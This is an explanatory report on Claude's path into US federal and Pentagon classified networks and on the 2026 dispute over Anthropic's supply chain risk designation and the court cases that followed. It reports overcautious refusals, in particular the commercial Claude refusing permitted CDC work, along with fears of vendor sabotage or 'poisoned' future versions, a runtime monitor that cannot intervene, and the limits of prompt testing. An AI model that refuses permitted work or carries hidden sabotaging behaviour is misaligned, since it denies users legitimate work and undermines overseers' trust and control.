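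But the practical argument supports having one list, and GSA could write a common list of forbidden uses just as easily as a common permission for all lawful uses. The choice depends on how much one trusts existing law. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that current law was not written to address. For example, it may be legal to buy a single record about a person, but a model can combine millions of such records into something much more intrusive. An agency's own lawyers are also the first to decide whether a use is lawful, and few outsiders can challenge them when the work is secret. However, a usage policy is a company's private decision, which voters can't change and the company can revise at any time.

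A supplier's freedom to refuse uniform terms depends on how much business it would lose. GSA has increased that potential loss through OneGov, a programme in which it negotiates prices and terms for the whole government and deals more directly with technology makers. In August 2025, Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement to offer Claude to all three branches of government. GSA removed Claude from its purchasing channels during the dispute of early 2026, but expanded the agreement on 27 October (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Agencies now get 40% off Claude when they pay by the token, with no minimum purchase. GSA also planned to add its AI clause to the schedule contracts on 6 November.

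## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks through AWS and Palantir

GSA's rules apply to ordinary federal purchasing, but Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks earlier and by a different route, inside Palantir software running on AWS. The arrangement is unusually well documented because Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court in 2026 over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, and both had to explain what a lab can still do once its model is on a classified network.

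### From Palantir's platform to Claude Gov

Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership with AWS on 7 November 2024. Palantir had just added the Claude 3 and 3.5 models to its AI Platform, which connects language models to a customer's own data. Claude ran through Amazon SageMaker, an AWS service for hosting AI models. Palantir already held IL6 accreditation, the level for secret data, for the environment Claude ran in. Few companies had that accreditation, but Anthropic could rely on its partners'. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) pointed out that the government's rush into AI favoured companies that had already mastered its contracting rules.

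Claude is usually a small part of what the user sees. Albergotti (2026) spoke with people at Palantir and reported in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of a custom Palantir application. They often make the application easier to use or search its data for patterns. An officer may therefore depend on Claude without opening it directly.

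In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, again through partners' platforms. Anthropic announced the models publicly that June, saying it had built them using feedback from government customers and that only people in classified environments could use them. They are better at certain languages and at cybersecurity data, and they refuse less often when given classified material. It makes sense for a commercial model to refuse to work on a secret document that the user might have stolen, but the same refusal makes it useless to an intelligence analyst. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could also run in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025). By early 2026 agencies could get Claude through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud as well as through Palantir, according to Albergotti.

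Anthropic also made a direct two-year agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. Under it, Anthropic would build prototypes fine-tuned on military data and exchange performance data and operational feedback with the department. That could have taught Anthropic a good deal about how well its models did military work. But Palantir and AWS kept their roles. In the same announcement, Anthropic described Claude as part of Palantir's work on classified networks and said that Claude Gov ran on AWS infrastructure. So even with a direct contract, Anthropic still could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude from day to day.

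### What Anthropic can do after delivery

Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic has almost no power over it. In its order of 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on these facts, which the Pentagon did not rebut:

- Anthropic's part in deployment is limited to providing the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor.
- After that, it can't access the model, alter it or shut it down.
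- It can't see the prompts that the Pentagon's users send.
- A deployed model is static, so it doesn't change or degrade on its own. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it completely.
- Before each new model goes into use, outside cloud companies and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations. Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise these, and only responds to feedback and requests.

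In the evaluations, testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with answers from earlier baselines and from people. The Pentagon therefore knows more than Anthropic about how a given version behaves in military work.

The court described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Only some of them carry over to Claude Gov.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
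|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, which includes refusing some requests | Anthropic trains the model for national security work, with fewer refusals over classified material |
| Runtime safeguards | Software detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | A monitor records a risk score for each prompt; it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't read the scores |
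| Usage policy | The full commercial policy | A looser policy that keeps two bans |

The monitor could still be useful to the Pentagon's own inspectors, but it is unclear whether anyone reads the scores.

Most of these facts come from declarations by Anthropic's own staff, chiefly Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. They count as undisputed because the Pentagon offered no evidence against them, though that is weaker support than an independent inspection would give. The Pentagon did have a strong reason to contest them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, had warned in a memo of 2 March 2026 that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. In a declaration of 17 March he called such interference "reasonably likely". In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions, and the government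 later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". The government probably would not have dropped its most alarming argument if it had found a way for Anthropic to reach the models.

The Pentagon took a broader position in a parallel case before a federal appeals court in Washington. The court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic that September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In that case, Michael listed ways Anthropic could affect its models even after delivery, and mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that only the Pentagon could give those engineers access, and that they would work under its oversight. More precisely, then, Anthropic has no access of its own, though its engineers may sometimes work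 on a deployed model with the Pentagon's permission. They would presumably not be free to tell Anthropic what they saw.

### The looser policy and its two bans

Anthropic's ordinary usage policy, with a government addendum, applied to the Pentagon. According to the court, by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, some kinds of intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic seems to have loosened the policy over time. When the Palantir partnership began, the policy's exceptions for government customers covered uses such as legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis but excluded malicious cyber operations and the design or deployment of weapons.

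Anthropic kept two bans throughout, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting a machine kill without a human decision. Both were in force while the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to several companies' models. The Pentagon asked to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but not the two bans.

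Anthropic's reasons for the limits were partly technical. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. In surveillance, it thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user had intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Anthropic set the limits because it knew how its models fail, and that it was not questioning the military's expertise in running operations.

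Albergotti answered that the maker of a fighter jet may warn the military that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force, but it doesn't ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. This comparison works fairly well for the ban on autonomous weapons, to the extent that the ban rests on reliability. A warning and good test results might be enough, and the ban should then lapse as the models improve. The comparison works less well for surveillance, because a more reliable model would make mass surveillance more effective, and the people under surveillance have no part in the contract and can't test the product.

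### Training, contracts and the next version

According to its brief, Anthropic can influence the Pentagon's use of a model "only prior to operational deployment". The Pentagon ended up close to the same view in the California case, where it argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. They still disagreed about whether the Pentagon's tests would catch that. The court pointed out that the Pentagon had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and that the Pentagon decides when a new model goes into use. Testing with prompts reveals a model's ordinary behaviour well, but is less likely to reveal behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. That weakness applies to any laboratory's model, though, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

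Trained refusals still work on a secret network, but Anthropic's two remaining bans, on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, are very hard to build into a model. If an application asks Claude to rank a list of possible targets, Claude can't tell whether an officer will approve the strike afterwards, which determines whether this is autonomous warfare. Mass surveillance depends on scale, and a single search looks the same whether it is one of ten or one of ten million. Palantir's software and the Pentagon's procedures determine whether an officer approves a strike and how many searches are run, so a model that tried to enforce these bans would have to guess, and would probably refuse a lot of legitimate work.

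Anthropic's remaining means of control was the contract, so it had to rely on companies such as Palantir to take the two bans seriously. But according to Albergotti, Palantir refuses on principle to control how the US government uses its technology. A contract can still work when the customer asks first. In September 2025 Albergotti's outlet, Semafor, reported that Anthropic had turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement because it would not make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Those contractors could perhaps have gone ahead without telling Anthropic, but they asked permission and accepted the refusal, or at least complained to the White House instead of ignoring the rule.

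The Pentagon's conduct also suggests that the two bans had some force. It spent months trying to remove them, even though Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It may have done so because its lawyers and contractors would have obeyed the bans, or because its leaders objected in principle to a supplier setting rules for the military. Michael told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would follow existing law on surveillance but would not let suppliers set its operating rules.

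An offer to allow exceptions made the dispute worse. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans, which he described as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and Anthropic says it proposed contract language giving up any operational veto. If Michael's account is right, Anthropic was offering to relax an absolute ban. But the Pentagon understandably heard the offer as a demand for control, since a commander facing an incoming missile would not want to have to call a software company.

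Anthropic's last means of control is to refuse to supply later versions. This takes effect slowly, as the old model falls behind, and works only if no rival can replace it. In early 2026 Claude was one of the few frontier models available for classified work, so the threat had some weight, though Anthropic never made it openly. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In February Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might force it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. A laboratory facing such an order could withhold its next model only if it could resist the order.

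### The CDC's refused prompts

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had the opposite problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused to help with work that Anthropic was willing to allow. It is unclear which prompts Claude refused, or whether the refusals came from the model's training or from a runtime safeguard. An agency that studies dangerous diseases may well need to ask questions that a commercial model should not answer for an unknown user.

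Anthropic needed outside partners' help to fix the problem. The court accepted Anthropic's statement that it had acted promptly once it knew of the issue, but the repair took some time. In an email to the Pentagon during the contract talks, Anthropic said the issue was "now almost resolved". The emails in that exchange begin on 4 December 2025.

Government lawyers later repeatedly cited the incident as one reason the Pentagon had lost trust in Anthropic. The court found little significance in the incident. Nothing in the record indicated that the CDC thought Anthropic had added the limits maliciously or even carelessly, or was unhappy with the solution.

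The incident does show that an agency may not discover a built-in limit until it blocks work. The Pentagon's practice of testing each version on realistic prompts is a sensible way to guard against that. It would also have been a reasonable answer to the government's worry about hidden refusals in Claude.

### The question about Venezuela

In early January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to DefenseScoop, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had used Claude to help with the operation through its contract with Palantir. How much Claude contributed is uncertain. Albergotti wrote that it appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid but played no meaningful role in seizing Maduro.

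What happened next is disputed. A senior defence official told Albergotti that an Anthropic official had discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive during one of the companies' regular check-ins. By this account, the executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved and, alarmed that it might resist the use of its technology in a military operation, reported the conversation to the Pentagon.

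Michael gave a slightly different account in an interview covered by Fortune (2026), saying that Anthropic had asked Palantir whether its AI was used in the raid. That is milder than disapproval, but the Pentagon and Palantir still took the question as a possible threat to their access. Michael described the episode as the moment he realised how heavily the department relied on Anthropic, and he told Pirate Wires that the period after the raid was the real "trigger point" in the contract talks.

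Anthropic called the account given to Albergotti "false". Its spokesman said the company had not discussed the matter with industry partners, or expressed concerns to them, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That wording does not rule out a conversation in which the raid came up. The dispute may be about the tone and purpose of a few sentences, which only the people in the conversation could settle.

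The court discussed what appears to be the same exchange, which it called the "Operation Incident", without naming Venezuela or Palantir. It had only Michael's statement that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company supplying software for military operations. The record did not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's ability to do the work, the morality or legality of the use, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Both sides accepted that, before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company had no objection. Nobody claimed that using Claude in the raid had broken the usage policy, and even Michael's memo described the use as "clearly permitted" by the terms of the prime contractor's agreement.

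A laboratory that can't see prompts or logs has few ways to find out what its customers are doing, and the most obvious is to ask the integrator. Anthropic may not have been thinking about enforcement when it spoke to Palantir, but to check compliance with its two bans, it would have had to start with much the same question. The Palantir executive told the Pentagon, Palantir's main customer, about the conversation. After the reaction that followed, any laboratory would hesitate to ask an integrator how the military had used its model.

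The Pentagon's alarm was understandable too. Military planners told Albergotti's outlet that they feared relying on Palantir and then discovering, during an operation, that a supplier's rule prevented them from using its product. Given the court's findings, Claude would have kept running whatever Anthropic thought of the raid, so the rule could have stopped an operation only if Palantir or the Pentagon had decided to obey it. A slower but more realistic danger was that Anthropic, if it objected, could have refused to supply Palantir with the next version of Claude. Palantir would then have had to choose between keeping an ageing model and rebuilding its applications around a competitor's.

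## The supply chain risk designation of Anthropic and its effect on cloud companies

The contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down in the last week of February 2026. The government then ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth told every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic. AWS, Microsoft and Google are all military contractors that sell Claude. The Pentagon also formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This designation lets an agency exclude a supplier from its systems and from its contractors' work on them. One court has struck down the first designation, and another has upheld the second.

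### From the ultimatum to the removal order

Hegseth met Dario Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. The government did not dispute Heck's account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in San Francisco, which heard one of the two cases. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance "understandable". He did not suggest that the models were unsafe or compromised. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

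The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, later counted this against the government.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he wrote that the technology could not safely be used for some purposes, and that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted.

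President Trump answered on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In the same post, he barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic and required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

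Emil Michael dated his four-page risk memo Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

On 5 or 6 March (the two courts give different dates), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks within 180 days, by about the start of September. Each part also had to take the products off the lists and marketplaces the department uses to buy technology. The order covered all existing and future contracts with defence companies, so it applied to integrators and cloud companies as well as Anthropic.

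### Removals at the civilian agencies

The civilian agencies moved much faster. On 27 February GSA told agencies that it would immediately suspend all Anthropic models on USAi, its platform that gives federal staff access to several companies' models. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. State Department staff received internal messages with instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub [subcontractor]". On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model.

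Other agencies followed over the next week. The Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of that week. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access until further guidance. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models.

GSA ran USAi, so it could withdraw Claude from every agency using the platform without asking whether their work depended on the model. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to look for dependencies and alternatives, after it had already announced that it would disable Claude. The Pentagon, by contrast, needed months to remove Claude because it was built into Palantir's applications and other contractors' products.

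Some contractors to civilian agencies switched too. One Anthropic partner, which had a multi-million-dollar annual contract with the company, moved to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The court's findings include no objection to Anthropic's usage policy from either the agency or the partner.

### The bar on dealing with Anthropic

Hegseth's post applied to any "contractor, supplier, or partner that does business with the United States military". Read literally, it barred AWS from selling Claude to a hospital through Bedrock while AWS also ran clouds for the Pentagon. Microsoft would have had to remove Claude from Foundry, and Google from its marketplace. Anthropic also rents much of the computing power for its models from large cloud companies, so a complete boycott would have threatened its ability to run Claude at all, even for customers who bought directly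 from Anthropic.

Judge Lin called this a secondary boycott, because it pressured Anthropic through companies that had no part in the dispute. The government conceded in her court that no statute authorised it. Its lawyers argued that she should assume Hegseth had not meant what he wrote, since he lacked the power to order it. But he never withdrew the post. At a hearing on whether to block it, the government's lawyer would not agree to such an order and told Lin that the Pentagon "will take action as needed".

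An order with no legal basis can still be effective against a company that depends on government business. As Lin pointed out, the Pentagon has wide discretion over which contractors it uses, so it could enforce the boycott by quietly giving no new work to companies that ignored it. A cloud company that lost a contract this way would have trouble proving the reason. It would also have to weigh that risk against the income from one laboratory's models, while it had others to sell.

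The designation had effects well beyond defence. Several law firms warned clients that it might be best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions. Defence contractors began to assess how much they relied on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members had no clear guidance on what to do if they had already used Claude to help build a product they sold to the government.

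Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. Anthropic made this forecast as a party to the case, and it was never tested because Lin blocked the measures within a month. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew that spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her order was already in force by then.

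The three hyperscalers kept selling Claude, and AWS and Google added Anthropic's newest models that summer. The trade associations TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Information Technology Industry Council, which together represent all three companies, supported Anthropic in a joint brief to the appeals court in Washington (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). The cloud companies had a direct interest in the outcome because a government that can forbid its contractors to deal with one AI laboratory can do the same to others.

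### Two narrower designations

The formal designations did not repeat Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. The Pentagon based them on two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Congress passed the first in 2010, out of concern that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. The second is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The laws define a supply chain risk in similar ways, but the differences decided the two cases.

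| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product or its data |
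| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | Not in the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Required beforehand, except in urgent cases |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
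| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld (25 September 2026) |

The government said the designation under section 3252 excluded Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor from purchases "involving national security systems". The regulations exempt equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. Section 4713 is broader because it lets an agency bar subcontracts that rely on the excluded supplier for any of the agency's work. Neither law lets the Pentagon forbid a contractor from dealing with Anthropic in its other business.

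The formal designations barred AWS from supplying Claude to the Pentagon or using it in a service for the Pentagon. AWS could still sell Claude to everyone else and rent computers to Anthropic. The restrictions were harder to apply to AWS's customers. A defence contractor might buy Claude on Bedrock and use it to write code for both an airline and the navy. AWS sees one account and has no reason to know which project a prompt belongs to. The contractor has to keep the two projects separate, and the simplest way to do that may be to stop using Claude for both.

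### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, on 9 March. It needed two cases because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under section 4713. They soon went in opposite directions:

- On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the President's directive, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation.
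- On 2 April, the government appealed against the injunction but did not ask for an emergency stay.
- On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case.
- On 3 June, after Anthropic had responded to the Pentagon's evidence, Hegseth declined to reconsider the section 4713 designation.
- On 27 August, Lin gave judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.
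- On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

In April the D.C. Circuit weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. The court refused to block the designation, which left one designation in force and another blocked. This confused contractors, and Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, complained of "substantial business uncertainty" in PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

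The Pentagon does not seem to have fully used the surviving designation. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an opinion piece hostile to the designation, cited reports that the administration was complying with Lin's injunction and letting staff and contractors keep using Claude. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary in a litigation database, reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and started to remove Claude. But government lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. The removal probably began in March and slowed or stopped after the injunction.

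Meanwhile, parts of the government were seeking more of Anthropic's technology. In April, Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to deploy Mythos around then.

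### The government's case

The government's first argument was that no supplier should have a veto over how the military fights. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the only outside brief that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. The brief argued that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk, even without intending sabotage.

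The second argument was that commanders need to know before an operation whether their tools will work, and a language model may refuse a task for reasons nobody can fully predict. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution of broad principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into the model and on occasions when those restrictions had stopped government users' work. It added that the question about Claude's role in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals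 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

The third was trust. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond the law, and again when, in his view, it asked for a role in approving operations. It rose further when Anthropic argued its case in the press during private talks and when one of its executives questioned a military use of Claude. In court the government also cited a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that much of the Pentagon's and OpenAI's messaging was "just straight up lies". Lin noted that the memo leaked on 4 March, so it could not have influenced a decision signed the day before.

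Another argument for the designation was that if the Pentagon only ended its own agreement with Anthropic under ordinary purchasing rules, Claude would still come in through contractors. Lin answered that Michael hadn't mentioned this problem in his memo and that ordinary rules seemed able to deal with it. She cited a rule against subcontracts above $45,000 with companies that the government has barred, but that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, which could include some products containing Claude. The Pentagon may well have needed a stronger power to keep Claude out of its contractors' work, though this wouldn't justify banning their unrelated business with Anthropic.

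### Why the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic

Judge Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert attacks. She reasoned that an "adversary" who may "sabotage" or "subvert" a system acts in secret, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. By the end of the case, the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models, so its only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company. Lin held that asking questions or being stubborn about a contract does not make a supplier a potential adversary.

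The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he sent six identical letters to congressional committees that asserted this without discussing any alternatives. An obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude for the systems where its limits mattered.

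More broadly, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She relied on the wording of the posts, in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", and on their timing, a day after Amodei's public statement. She also held that due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. In her view, Anthropic could have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about its access to deployed models if the government had asked.

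She also found that eight civilian agencies, including GSA, the Treasury and the State Department, had issued unlawful orders when they carried out the President's directive. The same claim failed against five others, including NASA, because they had taken only interim steps. Her ruling left every agency free to choose another supplier by lawful means, for example because it prefers a different model or dislikes Anthropic's terms.

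### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. Its central holding is that section 4713 does not require bad intent. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges based this on the dictionary meanings of two verbs. To "manipulate" is to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, and to "deny" is to decline to grant or allow it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On those meanings, a laboratory that trains a model to refuse certain tasks has arranged the model's design so that it declines them. The majority accepted that Anthropic does this "with noble intentions".

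CCIA overstates the conflict between the two rulings on the statutes when it writes that the D.C. Circuit "found the opposite" of Judge Lin. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under section 3252, whose narrower definition requires an adversary. A company can fall outside that definition and still be covered by the broader statute that the D.C. Circuit considered.

The two courts disagree about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but held that the Pentagon excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. Michael's memo supports both views, since he listed the contract terms and the hostile publicity as separate causes of the rising risk. His email of 4 March suggests that Anthropic could still have reached a deal by signing, which favours the D.C. Circuit's explanation. But the email also makes the danger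 look less serious, because an agency that really feared sabotage by Anthropic would be unlikely to be finalising a contract with it.

The majority held that the need to move quickly justified acting without prior notice and hearing Anthropic afterwards. It also found that any error was harmless because the Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March and rejected Anthropic's response in June. Anthropic had pointed out that the claim of urgency was weak because the Pentagon was requiring the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

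The majority also said that Hegseth did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor, and could choose "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense. This reasoning makes a laboratory more vulnerable to exclusion the more widely resellers and integrators spread its model. If Claude had been in one Pentagon system under one contract, the department could have studied and restricted that use. Because Claude was in many contractors' products, the time and expense of examining each one became a reason to exclude them all.

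### The missing kill switch

Anthropic told both Lin and the D.C. Circuit that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in the Pentagon's copies of Claude. Lin found that this defeated the government's main argument. The D.C. Circuit majority considered it irrelevant, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

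This answer is partly convincing. The Pentagon can test a new version for unwanted refusals, but testing can't remove them, and rejecting the version leaves the department with the old one. Models fall behind within months, so a customer that depends on one laboratory eventually has to accept that laboratory's choices.

The answer is weaker as an account of this dispute, because Anthropic's two bans were only contract terms. The majority pointed to other restrictions that are built into the model, such as refusals to help make biological or chemical weapons. It also relied on past refusals of government users' requests, but the known case, at the CDC, involved the commercial version of Claude. Extending that evidence to the Pentagon's classified networks requires assuming that Anthropic would train its two bans into a future version, and that this would work well enough to stop an operation.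 This is a prediction about a model that did not exist, though the majority could allow for the possibility because the statute concerns risk and judges defer to the Pentagon's assessment of that risk.

The majority's reading also covers far more than Anthropic. OpenAI and Google train their models to refuse some requests too. A cloud company that runs a classifier in front of a model is controlling the model's operation so as to deny certain uses, and section 4713 applies to "any person". On the majority's definitions, AWS could pose a supply chain risk by blocking an agency's prompts, even with its ordinary abuse filter. The Pentagon would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would work. The need to make those findings is now a supplier's main protection, and in Anthropic's case the D.C. Circuit accepted them with considerable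 deference.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, and that in a list beginning with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", it refers to deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She read the law's history as showing that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Clearinghouse wrongly summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition.

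Henderson also considered the company that would replace Anthropic, which would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A supplier that agrees under that threat may still publish a usage policy, but it has much less reason to insist on it. After Anthropic asked for a rehearing, Kevin Frazier made a related criticism of the majority's method. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argued that Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind conflict with the dictionary meanings the majority used.

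The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 although the older law used "an adversary", and presumably chose the broader words on purpose. Henderson's reading fits the rest of the list better, since "maliciously" would add little if the same act without malice also counted. The text allows both readings, but only hers significantly limits the power.

### After the September ruling

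The ruling bars the Pentagon's contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, but it does not revive Hegseth's ban on their other dealings with Anthropic. Lawyers at Blank Rome still advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If contractors do stop, the Pentagon could get part of the effect of the unlawful boycott without ordering it.

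Cloud companies can still sell Claude to civilian agencies, so AWS GovCloud offers it at security levels designed for military data, even though the military can't use it there.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to rehear and reverse such rulings, but not how often it refuses requests to do so.

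The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Bot Mutiny cites WIRED's prediction that appeals over the two rulings could last for years. In the meantime, the section 4713 designation stays in force, and a contractor that builds Claude into a product for the Pentagon risks having to remove it.

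## OpenAI models at the Pentagon, first through Microsoft and then by direct agreement

On 27 February 2026, the day the President ordered agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Microsoft had already been offering OpenAI's models to the Pentagon since 2023, when OpenAI's own usage policy still banned military use.

### Microsoft's sales during OpenAI's ban

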